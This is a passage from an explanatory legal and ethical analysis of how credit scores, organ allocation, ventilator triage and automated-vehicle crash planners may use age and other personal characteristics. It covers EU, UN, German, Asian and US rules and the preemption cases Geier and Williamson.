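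In an earlier call for evidence, 85% of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question supported a fairness principle, according to the Department for Transport's summary of responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Many worried that cars would fail to recognise children, wheelchair users or people with guide dogs, and some suggested recording the protected characteristics of people involved in crashes. Opponents said that fairness had nothing to do with road safety, or that planned UN rules already covered it. None of the organisations that responded was a disability group.

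The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A day later, the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which backed the draft as a sensible foundation. The government does not appear to have published its response yet. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the final statement would be submitted for its approval in 2027. The department expects the wider rules to be in place in the second half of that year.

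## Where law lets a machine weigh age

Lenders, transplant programmes and hospitals use formulas to decide who gets something valuable or scarce, and age often helps predict the outcome they care about. Lawmakers and civil rights officials have therefore had to decide how these formulas may use age.

### Credit scores

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits age discrimination in lending, but Regulation B, which implements the act, makes an exception for statistical scoring. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may use age as a predictive variable if it built its scoring system from data and can show that the system is statistically sound. But the lender may not assign "a negative factor or value" to the age of an applicant who is 62 or older.

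In the simplest scoring formula, age has a single coefficient:

score = b × age + points for everything else

If b is positive, a 70-year-old gets more points for age than anyone younger, so the formula complies. If b is negative, the formula breaks the rule, no matter how small b is or how well the formula predicts who will repay.

Other systems give points by age band. Besides banning negative points, the commentary requires these systems to give applicants aged 62 or older at least as many points as the most favoured younger band. The figures below are invented.

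| Age | Points the repayment data support | Points the lender may use |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0 | 0 |
| 30–44 | 12 | 12 |
| 45–61 | 20 | 20 |
| 62 and over | 14 | 20 |

None of the original point values is below zero, but the lender still has to raise the oldest band from 14 points to 20, or cut the middle-aged band to 14. Either change makes the score a slightly worse predictor. Younger applicants have no such protection, so a 25-year-old with a perfect record can get 20 fewer points than a 50-year-old because of age alone.

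A machine-learned score may have no single coefficient for age, because the effect of age can depend on the other inputs. The lender could still check for a penalty by changing only the age of each older applicant, rescoring the applicant at every younger age, and seeing whether the score ever rises. A tester could do the same with the age of a simulated pedestrian.

The law lets lenders use age more freely in a formula than in a loan officer's judgment. A loan officer may not base a decision on age directly and may use it only to interpret other facts, for instance by asking whether an applicant will retire before paying off the loan. Lenders may not normally consider race or sex at all, whether they use a formula or a loan officer.

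The CFPB rewrote parts of Regulation B in 2026 but kept the age exception as worded in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule took effect on 21 July. It eliminates the "effects test", the lending version of indirect discrimination, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

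The first change affects how the law treats proxies. Suppose a score ignores age but deducts six points from people who apply in a branch instead of on a phone, and most of those people are over 62. Under the new commentary, this is discrimination only if someone designed or applied the criterion as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. Deducting the same six points for being over 62 remains illegal whatever the lender intended. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the act.

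Lenders may favour applicants aged 62 and over. If vehicle law copied this age exception, a vehicle could legally give an older adult's death a weight of 1.5, but it could not give a child's death that weight, because the older adult's death would then count for less than the child's.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, these patients swap donors, and software looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two others each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first patient can swap with either of the others, and either swap produces two transplants, so the software has to leave out one of the type B patients.

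*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public opinion to break such ties. The researchers first asked 100 people which patient characteristics an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the instructions had given it as an example, which probably inflated its support. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. This step partly answers Bigman and Gray's objection to the Moral Machine, because people could say that a trait shouldn't count at all. Most participants did not find race acceptable, and the researchers left it out.

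They then described eight patients to 289 other people. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Every participant chose who should get a single kidney in all 28 possible pairs. From these 8,092 choices, the researchers estimated a score for each patient, using a standard model of paired contests:

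probability of choosing patient A over patient B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

| Drinking and other health | Score at 30 | Score at 70 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare drinking, healthy | 1.000 | 0.070 | 14 |
| Rare drinking, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.024 | 10 |
| Heavy drinking, healthy | 0.103 | 0.011 | 9 |
| Heavy drinking, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.003 | 13 |

In the first row, the model predicts that people would choose the 30-year-old about 93% of the time. As Freedman and colleagues acknowledge, such ratios don't measure how much more one life is worth than another. Nobody had to choose between one younger patient and two older ones, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

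In 20 simulations of five years each, the new version and the standard software both matched about 61.7% of patients overall. The standard software matched every type of patient at about the same rate, while the new version matched the most preferred type nearly twice as often as the least preferred. The difference mainly affected pairs who are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

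The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the same order. Kidney matchings tie easily because the software counts whole patients, so even a small difference in scores can decide between them. In a car, weights this close together would have very little effect, because a child weight of 1.007 changes the planner's choice only when the two risks are almost identical.

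The survey also can't show why people preferred the younger patients, because at least three possible reasons would produce the same scores. People may have expected a 30-year-old to recover better or to use the kidney for longer, or they may have felt that a 70-year-old had already had a fair share of life. Age is a predictor of benefit in the first two reasons and a measure of how much a life should count in the third.

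### Age in the official organ rules

American rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors openly use age. Under a policy introduced in 2014, the national transplant network estimates how long each adult candidate would survive after a transplant, based on age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous organ transplant. The 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival get priority for the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest.

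For a candidate without diabetes, the formula adds 0.047 for each year of age over 25, and a higher total means shorter expected survival. Age alone adds about 0.2 for a 30-year-old and 2.1 for a 70-year-old, and 2.1 is enough to keep the older candidate out of the top fifth for expected survival. Regulation B would forbid a coefficient with this effect in a credit score.

Transplant programmes receive federal money, so they have to comply with the Age Discrimination Act. The health department (HHS) has rules on when a programme may use age under the act's exception for normal operations and statutory objectives:

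1. Age stands in for some other characteristic.
2. The programme needs to measure that characteristic to operate normally or meet an objective set by law.
3. Age is a reasonable way to approximate it.
4. Measuring it directly for each person is impractical.

There is a good case that the survival formula meets all four conditions, because nobody can directly measure before an operation how long the patient will live after it. The case for the experiment's tie-breaker is weaker. Its scores measure public preferences, so a programme using them would still have to explain what being 70 is a proxy for.

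In 2011 the transplant network considered offering most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped the idea after federal officials raised concerns about age discrimination under the act.

### Ventilators in a pandemic

When COVID-19 reached the United States, many states had plans for rationing ventilators, and some ranked or excluded patients by age or disability. HHS's civil rights office challenged several of these plans. *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (HHS, 2020) describes the first settlement, over a 2010 document that allegedly allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities and appeared to mention age as a reason for exclusion. Alabama agreed to withdraw the document and not to use age cutoffs in future plans.

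Utah made broader changes, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). The state removed exclusions based on age and disability and required an individual assessment of each patient. It also stopped hospitals from considering a patient's long-term life expectancy. Tennessee had already agreed to consider only the risk of imminent death, and similar changes followed in North Carolina, parts of Texas, and Arizona.

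This example, with invented figures, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two patients need the same ventilator and will die without it. If they survive, the 75-year-old can expect to live another 10 years and the 25-year-old another 55.

| Measure | 75-year-old | 25-year-old | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the illness | 0.60 | 0.50 | the 75-year-old |
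| Expected years of life saved | 6 | 27.5 | the 25-year-old |
| Chance of surviving, with the younger life weighted at 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | the 25-year-old |

Only the first measure fits the Utah settlement. Utah also had to stop counting how long a patient would need the equipment. HHS objected that older and disabled patients often need longer treatment and would therefore lose priority. Ignoring duration could mean fewer survivors, since a ventilator that one patient needs for 20 days might save two patients who need it for 10 days each.

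Age can still play a small part in predicting survival. The Network for Public Health Law's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021) quotes HHS guidance that an individual assessment may include age "under limited circumstances". But a plan may not name age as a reason for lower priority, even as one factor among many. This is stricter than the kidney rules, perhaps because doctors can examine a patient's lungs and kidneys directly and so have less need to use age as a substitute.

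Direct measurements can mislead too. Many plans used a score of organ function that includes a test of movement. Gelila Selassie and Regan Bailey of the advocacy group Justice in Aging explain in Generations Today that someone with a neuromuscular disorder may do badly on that test even if their chances of recovery are good. HHS therefore required hospitals to adjust the scores for patients with disabilities. The Network for Public Health Law also cites a 2021 study in which the organ score overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with white patients.

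Utah kept age as a tie-breaker until November 2020, when it worked with HHS to remove it, according to the Center for Public Representation, a disability rights group that had joined the complaint. When patients tie under the new wording, the ventilator goes to the one who is declining more slowly. The commentary *Utah health care standards* argues that an age tie-breaker penalises older patients twice, because the first assessment has already counted the illnesses they developed with age. Selassie and Bailey prefer to break ties by lottery.

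The Alabama and Utah cases closed without a finding of liability. They show how HHS reads the law and what states were willing to accept, but a court could read it differently.

### The German triage rulings

Germany's constitution sets a similar limit. In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in favor of eight people with disabilities, finding that parliament had failed to protect them from discrimination if intensive care ran short. Doctors were relying on professional guidelines that treated serious existing illnesses and frailty as signs of a poor prognosis.

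The court accepted the patient's chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion, because it doesn't involve judging what a life is worth. It rejected long-term survival because doctors using that criterion would regularly turn away people whose disabilities shorten their lives, or who merely seem likely to die sooner. The aim would also become maximising lifespans instead of helping patients survive. The court repeated that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another, but added that parliament may still set criteria for allocating scarce treatment.

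Germany's parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival and explicitly barred them from considering disability, age or frailty. Two experienced intensive care doctors generally had to agree on each decision. Doctors couldn't take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

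Fourteen doctors and their union challenged section 5c, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of German disability organisations. In a decision published in November 2025, the court declared the section void from the beginning. It held that the section interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the power to regulate triage belongs to the states, not the federal parliament. Two of the eight judges dissented.

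The court struck down the section because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it, so it did not decide whether the section's criteria were acceptable. The court's 2021 ruling still stands, and lawmakers must therefore protect disabled patients. The Berlin government has told the city's parliament that it will work with the other states on a new nationwide rule, according to a document from the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin. The ban on cars weighing people's personal characteristics doesn't have the same weakness, because the German constitution expressly gives the federal parliament power over road traffic.

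### Predicting harm or valuing a life

One way to tell whether a formula uses age to predict a benefit or to value a life is to suppose that each person's outcome is already known. If a doctor knew which patients would survive the illness, age would add nothing to the first measure in the ventilator table, but it would still change the third, because the weight of 1.5 would favour the younger of two certain survivors.

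Life-years are harder to classify. A doctor who ranked patients by years left to live, and knew those years exactly, could ignore their ages, but older patients would usually still rank lower. This ranking combines a prediction of how long each patient will live with a value judgement that a survivor with 55 years left counts for more than one with 10.

The American rules allow this judgement for the longest-lasting kidneys, while HHS and the German court reject it for intensive care. The difference is partly defensible, because a patient who misses one of these kidneys can often stay on dialysis and wait for another, but a patient refused a ventilator will probably die. The crash in the running example is much closer to the ventilator case.

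### What a crash planner could use

A planner that used age to predict injury would favour different people from a hospital that used it to predict survival. In both cases, the benefit of choosing someone is:

benefit = chance of survival if chosen − chance of survival if not chosen

The benefit is the increase in a person's chance of survival. Both patients will die without a ventilator, so it most benefits the one more likely to recover with it, who will often be younger. A pedestrian whom the car avoids will almost certainly survive, so being avoided most benefits the person most likely to die if hit, who will often be older.

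This use of age would satisfy a rule like Regulation B if good crash data supported it, because it gives older people more protection. There is also a reasonable case that it meets the four conditions in the HHS rules. Age would stand in for frailty, which the planner needs to estimate to reduce deaths but has no time to measure directly. Neither rule binds a private carmaker, but the EU's vehicle rules also seem to allow age as a predictor of injury.

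The triage rules offer less support for weighing age, since HHS wants an individual assessment and under section 5c doctors had to ignore age. Both were meant to stop older or disabled patients from losing treatment because of assumptions about them, whereas in a crash a wrong assumption would more often harm younger people. A 30-year-old with brittle bones may look sturdy on camera, and the car would then underestimate the danger to them. A planner could reduce such errors by using direct evidence of frailty where it exists, such as a walking frame, and by giving age less weight when the camera's estimate of it is uncertain.

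A manufacturer that wanted to favour children could instead copy the kidney formula by having the planner predict how many years of life each person would lose. This would again give a child a weight of about 5.8, as in the life-years defence. Calling those years a prediction probably wouldn't satisfy the German and EU ban, because the planner would still weigh two equally certain deaths differently because of age.

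## Settings chosen by owners or tuned to a region

A manufacturer could try to avoid choosing a weight itself by letting each owner set one or by following the preferences of the country where the car drives. Either way, it has to build a car that accepts different weights, and the law forbids some of them.

### The ethical knob

In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that a passenger would set in advance to determine whom the car protects if it has to choose. At one end the car favours other people, in the middle it treats everyone equally, and at the other end it favours its occupants.

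The knob changes the occupant's weight in the planner's sum. The example below applies invented weights to the earlier choice between staying in the lane, with a 0.30 chance of killing a pedestrian, and hitting a barrier, which may kill the occupant.

| Knob position | Weight on the occupant | If the barrier risk is 0.20 | If the barrier risk is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully altruistic | 0 | hits the barrier | hits the barrier |
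| Partly altruistic | 0.5 | hits the barrier | hits the barrier |
| Impartial | 1 | hits the barrier | stays |
| Partly egoistic | 2 | stays | stays |
| Fully egoistic | only the occupant counts | stays | stays |

Only the impartial position leads to the lower risk of death in both cases.

Contissa and his co-authors expected the knob to change who is responsible. The defence of necessity may excuse a driver who saves their own life by harming a stranger. It doesn't fit a programmer's choice, because the programmer isn't in danger. The knob returns the choice to the person whose life is at risk. The user would then be responsible for the setting, and the manufacturer only for providing the knob and making the car follow it.

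One difficulty is that the passenger chooses the setting long before the emergency. Someone who picks the egoistic setting in their driveway is in no more danger than the programmer was and has just as much time to think. The setting may also affect people who never agreed to it, such as a child in the back seat of a car set to altruistic.

The philosopher Patrick Lin objected in a 2014 magazine article that adjustable ethics settings don't free the manufacturer from responsibility, because it designed the options and decided to offer them. American design-defect law supports this argument, because turning a knob to a position marked on it is an intended use of the product. In the first case in the table, the pedestrian's family could propose the same knob without its egoistic half as an alternative design, which would have cut expected deaths from 0.30 to 0.20 at almost no cost. The family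 might also be able to sue the owner, but that wouldn't make the design safer. If an owner never touches the knob, the car uses the manufacturer's default.

### One setting for everyone

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that the state should impose a single setting that minimises harm. They reasoned that personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off.

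This version uses the first case above. Anna and Ben will meet once, one in a car and the other on foot, and each is equally likely to be in the car. An impartial car hits the barrier, with a 0.20 chance of killing its occupant. An egoistic car stays in its lane, with a 0.30 chance of killing the pedestrian. The table gives each person's chance of dying.

| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is egoistic |
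|---|---|---|
| Anna's car is impartial | Anna 0.10, Ben 0.10 | Anna 0.25, Ben 0 |
| Anna's car is egoistic | Anna 0, Ben 0.25 | Anna 0.15, Ben 0.15 |

If Ben's car is impartial, Anna lowers her risk of dying from 0.10 to 0 by choosing the egoistic setting. If his car is egoistic, she lowers it from 0.25 to 0.15. Ben faces the same incentives, so they both choose the egoistic setting and each has a 0.15 risk of dying. A law that made both cars impartial would reduce each person's risk to 0.10.

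This can happen even if Anna isn't especially selfish. She may be willing to share the risk equally but not to carry it alone, and she can't see how other people have set their cars.

The table assumes that people are in cars and on foot equally often. Someone who always rides would be safer under the egoistic setting, so the mandatory setting isn't in everyone's interest. But someone who always walks has no setting to choose, and would face a 0.30 chance of death from other people's choices. That seems to strengthen the case for a mandatory setting, though on grounds of fairness rather than mutual benefit.

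The dilemma is also no reason to ban the altruistic half of the knob, because nobody has a selfish motive to use it. The objection to that half is that it can raise expected deaths, from 0.30 to 0.40 in the second case.

Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, also want the government to impose one standard, and think wide public discussion can settle its content. That is optimistic, given how long Germany's Ethics Commission and its critics have disagreed about counting lives. On liability, Luo and Mei argue that as cars become more intelligent, responsibility shifts back to decisions made before the crash, whether or not the software contains a moral rule.

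### Which positions the EU allows

The EU's rule against favouring occupants excludes every setting that gives them a weight above 1. The rule applies to the vehicle's design, so it holds even if the owner chooses the setting. An authority could not properly approve a car that offers an egoistic setting, even if the car left the factory set to impartial.

The impartial position is lawful. A partly altruistic one probably is too, because the regulation doesn't forbid giving outsiders priority, and being inside a car isn't a personal characteristic. It would also restore a driver's choice to accept death to spare others, which the German Ethics Commission thought automation took away. The fully altruistic position probably isn't lawful, because the European Commission requires the system to minimise risks to occupants as well as to other road users, and a car that gave its occupants a weight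 of 0 would ignore the risks to them.

A second knob that weighted people by age would be unlawful at every setting except equal weights. Under the regulation, the system "shall not provide for" such weighting, which seems to cover even an option the owner never switches on.

These limits apply only to the fully automated vehicles that the regulation covers. A private car that drives itself on the motorway but needs a driver ready to take over comes under separate UN rules. The EU ban doesn't cover such cars, though they are the most likely to have settings chosen by the owner.

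### Local customs and local weights

Regulators expect a car to drive differently in different places. The EU rules require it to obey the traffic laws of the country it is in, keep appropriate distances, avoid disrupting traffic, and use its horn where appropriate.

Most of this tuning improves the car's predictions. In a city where pedestrians often step out between parked cars, the planner should predict this and slow the car down. Where drivers normally leave short gaps, others are more likely to cut in front of a car that leaves a long one. Honking may be a polite warning in one country and an insult in another. All of these changes would make sense even if the car gave everybody a weight of 1.

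The Moral Machine's country clusters suggest a higher age weight for France than for Germany, but the EU ban allows no age weight in either country. In most other countries, a manufacturer could set a child's weight at 1.5 because local people favour the young, although it could still be liable after a crash. Some regional differences are possible even within the EU on questions the ban leaves open, such as whether a car saves the larger group.

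Local driving customs are sometimes hard to separate from the weight given to different people's interests. If drivers in a city rarely stop for pedestrians, a car that copies them saves its passengers' time by putting pedestrians at more risk. If drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, as in the American research that Yoldas and colleagues cite, that is a local custom too. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a setting just by showing that local drivers behave the same way.

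### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving with matching technical requirements. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model that countries can write into their own law. Twelve members, including the US, China, Japan and the EU, voted for it and three abstained, according to *ADS* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Those countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect in early 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

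The rules on harm are general. Under the January draft of the global regulation, quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the car's driving must not cause a collision and, if a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". According to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary of the adopted text by the law firm Shoosmiths, the system must also not create unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users.

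Sidley doesn't list a ban on weighing personal characteristics or on favouring occupants, and neither does Consumer Reports (2026) in its comments on the draft, so the EU's two bans may have no UN equivalent. The duty to mitigate severity could still restrict both settings, because an egoistic knob that raises expected deaths from 0.20 to 0.30 and a child weight that raises them from 0.30 to 0.40 don't obviously mitigate severity. But a manufacturer could reply that severity should be measured in life-years, or that the duty concerns how hard the car hits someone and not whom it hits.

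Members are also discussing who counts as a road user. Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, proposed including animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and members agreed to consider the idea further. If animals were included, the rule against unreasonable risk to other road users would presumably protect dogs, and a manufacturer would need to decide how much weight to give their safety.

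The US vote for the global regulation doesn't change US law. Sidley expected the US would almost certainly not adopt the text, although the text could influence regulators. The US road safety agency is separately updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions among the possible chapters.

### A competent and careful driver

Under the UN rules, an automated car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. What counts as careful driving differs between Mumbai and Munich, so the forum is preparing guidance on how to apply the standard. Under a proposal described in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, "accounting for national specificities". They may compare the car with a reference driver, define the behaviour expected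 of a careful driver, or combine the two, and no approach is presumed better. If they use data on real drivers, they should select and interpret it appropriately.

A car tuned to match average local driving would fail that last condition, because recordings of local traffic include drunk, distracted and impatient drivers. A manufacturer can use the recordings to learn when other drivers will pull out, but it has to decide separately which of their habits are careful enough to copy.

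The phrase "national specificities" gives little support for weighting people's lives differently by region. The standard is about how safely someone drives, which a survey about whom to save doesn't measure. According to UNECE, the guidance creates no new obligations, so it couldn't require a car to follow local moral preferences. It also isn't final; the forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027 (UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

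Consumer Reports objects that comparing a car with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. Without such criteria, manufacturers have more freedom to adapt their cars to local traffic, but an authority has more difficulty showing that a manufacturer has adapted them too far.

### Guidance in Japan, China and South Korea

The most detailed East Asian guidance comes from IATSS, a Japanese research foundation. Its *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, published in March 2026, describes choices for which developers, manufacturers, sellers and operators should not face criminal punishment. Police officials observed the project, but the guidelines aren't law, and the foundation accepts that they don't bind the courts.

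Like the EU, the foundation excludes age and sex, along with income and social status. It also holds that people outside the car should get at least as much protection as its occupants. To explain this, the guidelines compare two companies whose cars kill the same number of people, 94. The first company's cars kill 10 occupants and 84 people outside, and the second's kill 1 occupant and 93 people outside. Many buyers might prefer the second company's cars, but the foundation thinks the state shouldn't use the idea that occupants matter more as a reason to recommend them.

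The guidelines go further than German law in considering the number of people killed. If a car must kill either one person or several, it should in principle kill the one, even if that means hitting a pedestrian to save three occupants. The victim's family should receive compensation even though the choice was lawful, and the foundation suggests that the companies involved pay into a fund in advance.

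The foundation also wants cars to give less protection to people who helped create the danger, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. Taken literally, this rule would give less protection to a toddler who runs into the road, even though a toddler can't sensibly accept a risk. Small children run out more often than adults, so the rule could indirectly make age a factor again.

China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for developers in July 2025. Li (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, reports that the guidelines give priority to human life inside and outside the vehicle and call for cars to minimise harm when a crash is unavoidable. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, quotes Gong Ke, a member of the national ethics subcommittee on AI, as saying that developers must fully consider the public's values. His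 statement could encourage a manufacturer to consult surveys, but it falls well short of an instruction to use their results as weights.

South Korea's transport ministry published its guideline for autonomous cars in December 2020. KIDI's *자율주행차 동향* (2021), a bulletin from the country's insurance research institute, summarises the guideline's basic values. Cars should put human life first, not discriminate between people, show consideration for travellers with limited mobility, and follow human law and custom. The guideline therefore includes both equal treatment and respect for custom, and leaves the manufacturer to decide what to do when a custom treats people unequally.

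ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023) offers guidance on designing ethical decisions for fully autonomous cars but sets no requirements for their outcomes, so it doesn't settle these differences.

### Two versions of one planner

A manufacturer that uses regional weights must make sure the car switches between them. If a car uses a child weight of 1.5 outside the EU, that weight must change to 1.0 by the time the car crosses the border into the EU. The ETSC wants physical tests that a car recognises a border crossing and adapts to the new country's traffic rules, because it considers a document audit insufficient. The same tests could check the weights if they included a simulation with two people in the car's path on each side of the border.

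If the manufacturer already sells the same car in Europe with equal weights, an American family suing over the weight of 1.5 can use the European version as evidence of an alternative design. The manufacturer would struggle to argue that the change was impractical or too expensive. It could still argue that its American customers preferred the other setting, but the older adult in the road was not a customer.

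## Whether official approval blocks a lawsuit

A regulator's approval of a value setting usually doesn't protect the manufacturer from a later lawsuit. An American court will dismiss a claim because of that approval only if the claim conflicts with federal law, and no federal rule covers how a vehicle should weigh different harms in a crash. In the EU, the manufacturer escapes liability only if a legal requirement caused the defect. In Germany and Britain, motor insurance pays most victims, so the setting matters only if the insurer later tries to recover its money from the manufacturer.

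### Geier and Williamson

Under preemption, federal law displaces US state law, including lawsuits brought under it. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute. It is implied when a state rule conflicts with federal law, either because nobody could obey both or because the state rule obstructs the federal law's purpose.

The federal vehicle safety act of 1966 contains two clauses that seem to conflict. One stops a state from setting its own safety standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two standards are identical. The other, known as the saving clause (49 USC 30103(e)), provides that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Common law is law that judges have developed, and it includes most design-defect claims.

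The U.S. Supreme Court considered both clauses in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000). Alexis Geier suffered serious injuries when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing a seat belt, but the car had no airbag, which she argued made the design defective. The federal standard at the time required carmakers to put automatic protection in a growing share of their new cars, starting at 10%, but let them choose airbags, automatic seat belts or something else.

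The court held that the saving clause keeps lawsuits like Geier's outside the express ban on state standards but doesn't protect them from implied preemption. It then found, by five votes to four, that her claim conflicted with the standard, because a verdict for her would in effect have made airbags compulsory when regulators had deliberately sought a mix of devices. The regulators feared a public backlash against compulsory airbags, hoped carmakers would develop something better, and worried that airbags could injure children.

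The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011) involved a later version of the same standard. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a minivan. Two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The standard let carmakers install either type of belt in that seat, so Mazda argued that the family's lawsuit would take away a choice federal law allowed.

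This time the family won, because regulators did not particularly want to preserve the choice. They believed shoulder belts were safer and had left them optional in those seats mainly because of cost. Many federal standards reflect a judgement about cost, and the court reasoned that if every such judgement barred lawsuits, no standard could serve only as a minimum. The federal government also told the court that the lawsuit did not conflict with its standard.

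The result therefore depends on why the regulator left a choice open. The table applies both cases to invented federal rules on the child's weight in the running example.

| Federal rule | Older adult's family sues over a weight of 1.5 | Child's family sues over a weight of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | can go ahead | can go ahead |
| The weight must be 1.0 | can go ahead, since the car broke the rule | blocked |
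| Any weight from 1.0 to 1.5, so that regulators can compare different designs | probably blocked, as in *Geier* | probably blocked |
| Any weight from 1.0 to 1.5, because checking for one exact figure would cost too much | probably can go ahead, as in *Williamson* | probably can go ahead |

### No federal rule on weights

Federal safety standards currently cover equipment such as brakes and lights, and carmakers certify their own compliance, so they have no official approval to rely on.

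The brake standard shows how little these rules address a planner's decisions. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the US road safety agency (NHTSA) proposed in June to stop requiring hand- or foot-operated brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive. The cars would still have to stop within the same distances, but the agency said that whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation is "an independent question". On the same day, it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles.

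NHTSA has started work on rules for how driverless cars behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency would first ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" to test, and that it aims to finish before President Trump's term ends (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Morrison wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know for certain whether its car passes. A required weight of 1.0 could meet that condition if the agency also specified the simulation for measuring it. But the incidents that prompted the rulemaking involved construction zones and school buses, not choices between victims.

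The federal government came closest to addressing value settings in September 2016, when the Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* listed ethical considerations among 15 topics that manufacturers should cover in a safety assessment. The department acknowledged that a car might be able to protect one person only at another's expense, and that the car's programming would then strongly influence who was hurt. It asked manufacturers to develop such programming openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. A year later, under a new administration, the department replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which had 12 topics and left out ethics.

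Both documents were voluntary guidance, so neither could have preempted a lawsuit. The 2016 version could have helped a victim's lawyer, who might have asked the manufacturer which pedestrians it had consulted about the weight of 1.5.

The government's silence about weights may not block a lawsuit. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a boat and was killed by its propeller. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided against it, but the Supreme Court let her husband sue over the missing guard. In doing so, it rejected an argument similar to one a manufacturer might make, that the government's silence shows it wanted to leave weights to the industry.

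Even where a federal standard doesn't block a lawsuit, a jury can usually treat compliance as evidence that the design was reasonable. Texas, where several companies run robotaxis, goes further and presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if it met a mandatory federal standard. The presumption applies only if that standard covered the risk that caused the harm. For example, a manufacturer couldn't use its compliance with the brake standard to defend the software weighting that made its car swerve.

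### The 2026 bills

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in Congress in February, would require a manufacturer to prepare a "safety case", a set of claims, backed by evidence, that its automated driving system doesn't present an unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to explain how the system anticipates and responds to potential crashes, but the bill doesn't mention how to weigh one person's injury against another's. A regulator wouldn't have to approve the safety case before the car went on sale, a point that Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes about an earlier draft.

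The bill would stop states from banning the sale of a system that has a safety case. But it repeats the saving clause almost word for word, so a manufacturer that prepared a safety case could still face a design-defect claim. The safety case might even help the family, if it showed why the car swerved.

*Geier* would still apply. A manufacturer could argue that Congress chose safety cases to let companies try different designs, and that a verdict against one weight would remove that freedom. The bill's text gives this argument some support, since it lets each manufacturer argue for safety in its own way. But nothing in the bill suggests that Congress wants cars on the road to use different weights, as the regulators in *Geier* wanted a mix of airbags and seat belts.

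The *SELF DRIVE Act* has little support from Democrats so far. It advanced in February by 12 votes to 11, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). An earlier version passed the House unanimously, but its Senate counterpart never reached a floor vote, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

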